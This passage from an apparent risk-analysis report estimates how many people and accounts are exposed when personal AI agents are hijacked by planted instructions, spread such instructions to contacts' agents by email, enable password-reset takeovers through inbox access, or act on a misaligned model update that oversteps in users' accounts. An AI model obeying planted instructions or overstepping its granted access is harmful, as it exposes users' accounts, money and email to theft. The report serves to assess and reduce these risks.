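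Averaging any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). That implies a correlation between models of nearly 0.5. More capable models were more alike. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than others, but very few of the 21 pairs shared a company, so the test could easily have missed a difference. Ross and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues, who studied more than 350 language models, found about 60% agreement on wrong answers, and attributed it to shared architectures.

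Similarity between models can help when the models are right. In a simulated market with accurate information, prices stayed closer to true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that in a market of random traders.

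A planted instruction that many personal agents read could have a similar effect. Gray Swan's attacks worked on several models, so switching companies doesn't guarantee protection. But trading habits are not security failures, so the simulation is no basis for using 0.5 as the correlation between breaches. The 0.25 above is also only an illustration.

#### Attacks that spread

Agents can also infect each other. A hijacked agent with access to email could send the planted instruction to everyone its user knows. Suppose it writes to 200 contacts, 10% of whom have an agent that reads their email, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying. The average number of new hijackings is

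200 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.1.

The attack would die out after about 1.1 hijackings for every one that started it. If agents had a 5% chance of obeying, the top of the estimated range, each hijacking would cause one more. Above 5%, the attack would keep growing until someone blocked it or it ran out of agents to infect.

Doubling the share of people who delegate doubles this reproduction number, so harm can grow faster than delegation does. The simple calculation is too high, because email filters would stop some messages and contacts who know each other would receive several copies. Nagaraj and Lee, who also model such a threshold, warn that separating agents' computer systems may not contain an outbreak, because a compromised agent can persuade others in ordinary language.

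### An inbox opens other accounts

Many websites let people choose a new password through a link sent to their email address. An attacker with access to someone's inbox can request the link and use it to take over the account. An agent's permission to read email is enough for this attack, even if the agent can't send or delete anything. Permission to delete makes the theft harder to notice, because the attacker can remove the message.

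Counting every grant as one account misses this. If 65% of the 26 million delegators connect email, as in the split assumed earlier, agents can read 16.9 million inboxes. Suppose each inbox can reset the passwords of ten accounts that the user never connected to an agent. The total within reach is

78 million + 16.9 million × 10 = 247 million accounts.

More than two-thirds of these accounts are ones that nobody chose to delegate. The figure of ten is a guess, and it excludes accounts that require a phone code or other proof in addition to the emailed link. If it were 20, the total would be 416 million accounts, but the number of people exposed would still be 26 million, so a forecaster should report people and accounts separately.

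Other grants should get lower weights. A payment token limited to one shop and $50 gives no access to other accounts and caps the loss at $50. A read-only connection to an inbox can put more at risk than permission to spend a small amount, although reading usually ranks as the mildest permission by depth of access.

### Compromised agents and misaligned models

The table applies the failure rates estimated earlier to the same 26 million delegators, on the assumption that each gives an agent 100 tasks a year.

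| Failure | Central estimate per year | Range | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions hijack an agent | 13,000 hijackings | 130 to 1.3 million | Scattered, unless an attack spreads |
| Thieves take tokens from a provider | 520,000 people exposed | 130,000 to 1.3 million | None in most years, then millions at once |
| An agent oversteps in a user's account | 260,000 incidents | 26,000 to 2.6 million | Steady, with a jump if a new model is worse |
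| An agent makes a mistake the user would want undone | 26 million incidents | 5.2 million to 130 million | Steady and mostly small |

The ranges cover only the uncertainty in the failure rates. The rows also measure different kinds of harm. Most people whose tokens are stolen may never lose money, because the thief has to find something worth taking in each account.

A misaligned model needs its own exposure estimate because it fails wherever companies have deployed it. If three companies build agents on the same model, a fault in that model reaches the users of all three. Stein warns that a single bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure if such agents can act there.

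Suppose 60% of delegators, or 15.6 million people, use agents built on one model, and an update raises the rate of overstepping from 0.01% of tasks to 1%. If the company took two weeks to restore the old version, those people would give their agents about 60 million tasks in that time, resulting in about 600,000 incidents instead of 6,000.

Dormant grants matter less with a faulty model than in a token theft. A thief can use the tokens of people who gave up their agents a year ago, but a faulty model acts only when a user runs it. It may then be able to use every account that user has connected, including ones irrelevant to the task. The exposure is therefore the total number of grants held by active users' agents.

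Misalignment may also take longer to detect than token theft, where investigators can look for an intruder. A misaligned agent uses valid credentials from the provider's usual computers, and each user may notice only one odd purchase or missing email. The provider would have to compare thousands of complaints to find the pattern. Changing passwords would not help, because users would still be giving the same model access.

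### What financial authorities expect

Central banks and regulators now worry about many of the same links. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control both individual agents and groups of them. It also describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, and says that common technologies and providers are making the system more interconnected.

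The Bank's Financial Policy Committee also considered harm from agents that work as intended. If many customers' agents found the same better savings rate, they could move deposits faster than banks and regulators could respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). A forecast that counts only compromised and misaligned agents would leave out this risk. In the United States, the risk is smaller for now because the biggest banks are blocking outside agents from moving customers' money.

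The committee thinks agents still play a limited part in the most important financial functions. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms that completed the full survey used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy.

International bodies focus on suppliers. In August Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, told G20 finance ministers that frontier models could worsen cyber risk and called for more resilient outside providers (FSB, 2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports the FSB's concern that institutions using the same models and data could act alike and make a downturn worse. Participants in a workshop run by OSFI, Canada's banking regulator, said that models trained on similar data are more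 likely to fail together.

These warnings are good evidence that authorities take concentration seriously, but they don't give a probability. They also deal mostly with agents that financial firms use, and much less with agents that have access to consumers' inboxes. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating their model's inputs from real data is an unsolved problem.

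Regulators may have to rely less on human approval. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that keeping a person involved in every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", Euronext reports. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading if faulty models caused a market meltdown. These would protect markets, but they would not stop an agent from deleting someone's emails.

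### The case for smaller losses

Agents might prevent more fraud than they cause. An agent that checks a customer's transactions every day could spot a stolen card sooner, and US customers lose less if they report a theft quickly. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that financial institutions that don't adopt AI may be less able to control fraud. That is a reason for banks to use AI, but they can monitor transactions without giving an outside agent access.

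Agents would have to prevent roughly one fraud case in 20 among delegators to offset the cases they cause. Suppose fraud affects 5% of the 26 million delegators each year, or 1.3 million people. If one in ten people exposed by a token theft lost money, agents would cause about 65,000 cases on average, including the 13,000 hijackings. Preventing one fraud case in ten would mean 130,000 fewer cases, twice as many as the agents would cause. All of these inputs are uncertain, and the comparison ignores mistakes and overstepping. A bank could test the net effect by offering read-only monitoring to randomly chosen customers and comparing their losses with everyone else's.

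Limits on each grant can greatly reduce the losses if every account is compromised. If all 26 million delegators had a wallet with a $50 limit that did not refill, thieves who took every wallet could spend at most $1.3 billion, or $13 billion if the limit were $500.

Revoking tokens helps only if it happens quickly. The Drift intruder exported data for 11 days before anyone revoked the tokens. If five providers had equal shares, each would have access to about 3.4 million inboxes. A thief who could copy 300,000 inboxes a day would have nearly all of them after 11 days, but only 300,000 if the provider revoked the tokens after one day.

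*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) argues that payment systems offer a practical and reversible way to monitor and control agents. A card network could stop an agent's payments even if the agent's developer had lost control of it. This works better for money than for information, because a bank can sometimes recover a payment but nobody can recover a copied inbox.

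Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention can control irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that no review can catch the irreversible action before it happens. This assumption is too pessimistic when a purchase waits for the user's approval, but realistic when an agent can already read the whole inbox.

### Which reduction helps most

The measures below start from 78 million grants at five equal providers, with 247 million accounts within reach. Each measure halves one part of the exposure and leaves the rest unchanged.

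| Measure | Open grants | Accounts within reach | Accounts lost if one provider fails | Accounts lost if a shared flaw hits all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78 million | 247 million | 49 million | 247 million |
| Halve the number of delegators | 39 million | 124 million | 25 million | 124 million |
| Halve grant life, and nobody reconnects | 39 million | 124 million | 25 million | 124 million |
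| Halve grant life, and active users reconnect | 52 million | 165 million | 33 million | 165 million |
| Halve the number of other accounts each inbox opens | 78 million | 163 million | 33 million | 163 million |
| Halve concentration, with ten equal providers | 78 million | 247 million | 25 million | 247 million |

Halving delegation reduces the figures in every column, but half of the users also lose what the agent was doing for them. The FCA's *The Mills Review* says that British savers have £300 billion in low-interest accounts and that AI could help people manage money better. If savers earned one percentage point more on that money, they would gain £3 billion a year. Agents would deliver only part of this gain, but any evaluation of a policy that keeps people from using agents has to include the loss of that part as a cost.

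Shorter grants are less disruptive because they mainly remove access that nobody is using. The fourth row assumes that people actively use 26 million grants and renew them when they expire, while the other 52 million are dormant. Halving the life of the dormant grants removes 26 million of them. But active users have to reconnect more often, and Michael and Roesner note that people who see too many prompts tend to grant too much. Cancelling only grants that have gone unused for several months would avoid most of this problem.

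Halving concentration makes the largest ordinary breach smaller, but it raises the chance of at least one breach in a year from 9.6% to 18.3%. It does not protect against a flaw that all ten providers share. New providers therefore add more protection if they use different models, hosts and software.

Reducing depth could lower the total much more than halving delegation would. If email providers hid password-reset messages and login codes from agents, the 169 million accounts that depend on them would drop out of the total. Combined with the change in the fourth row, this would leave 52 million accounts within reach, 79% fewer than at the start. That is less than half the number that would remain if delegation were halved. People could keep their agents but would have to read their own login codes.

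Neither change would do much about a misaligned model, because its harm falls on accounts that people are actively using. Better protections against that failure are spending limits, confirmations sent through a channel the agent can't write to, and gradual releases of new models, so that a faulty one reaches thousands of people before it reaches millions.
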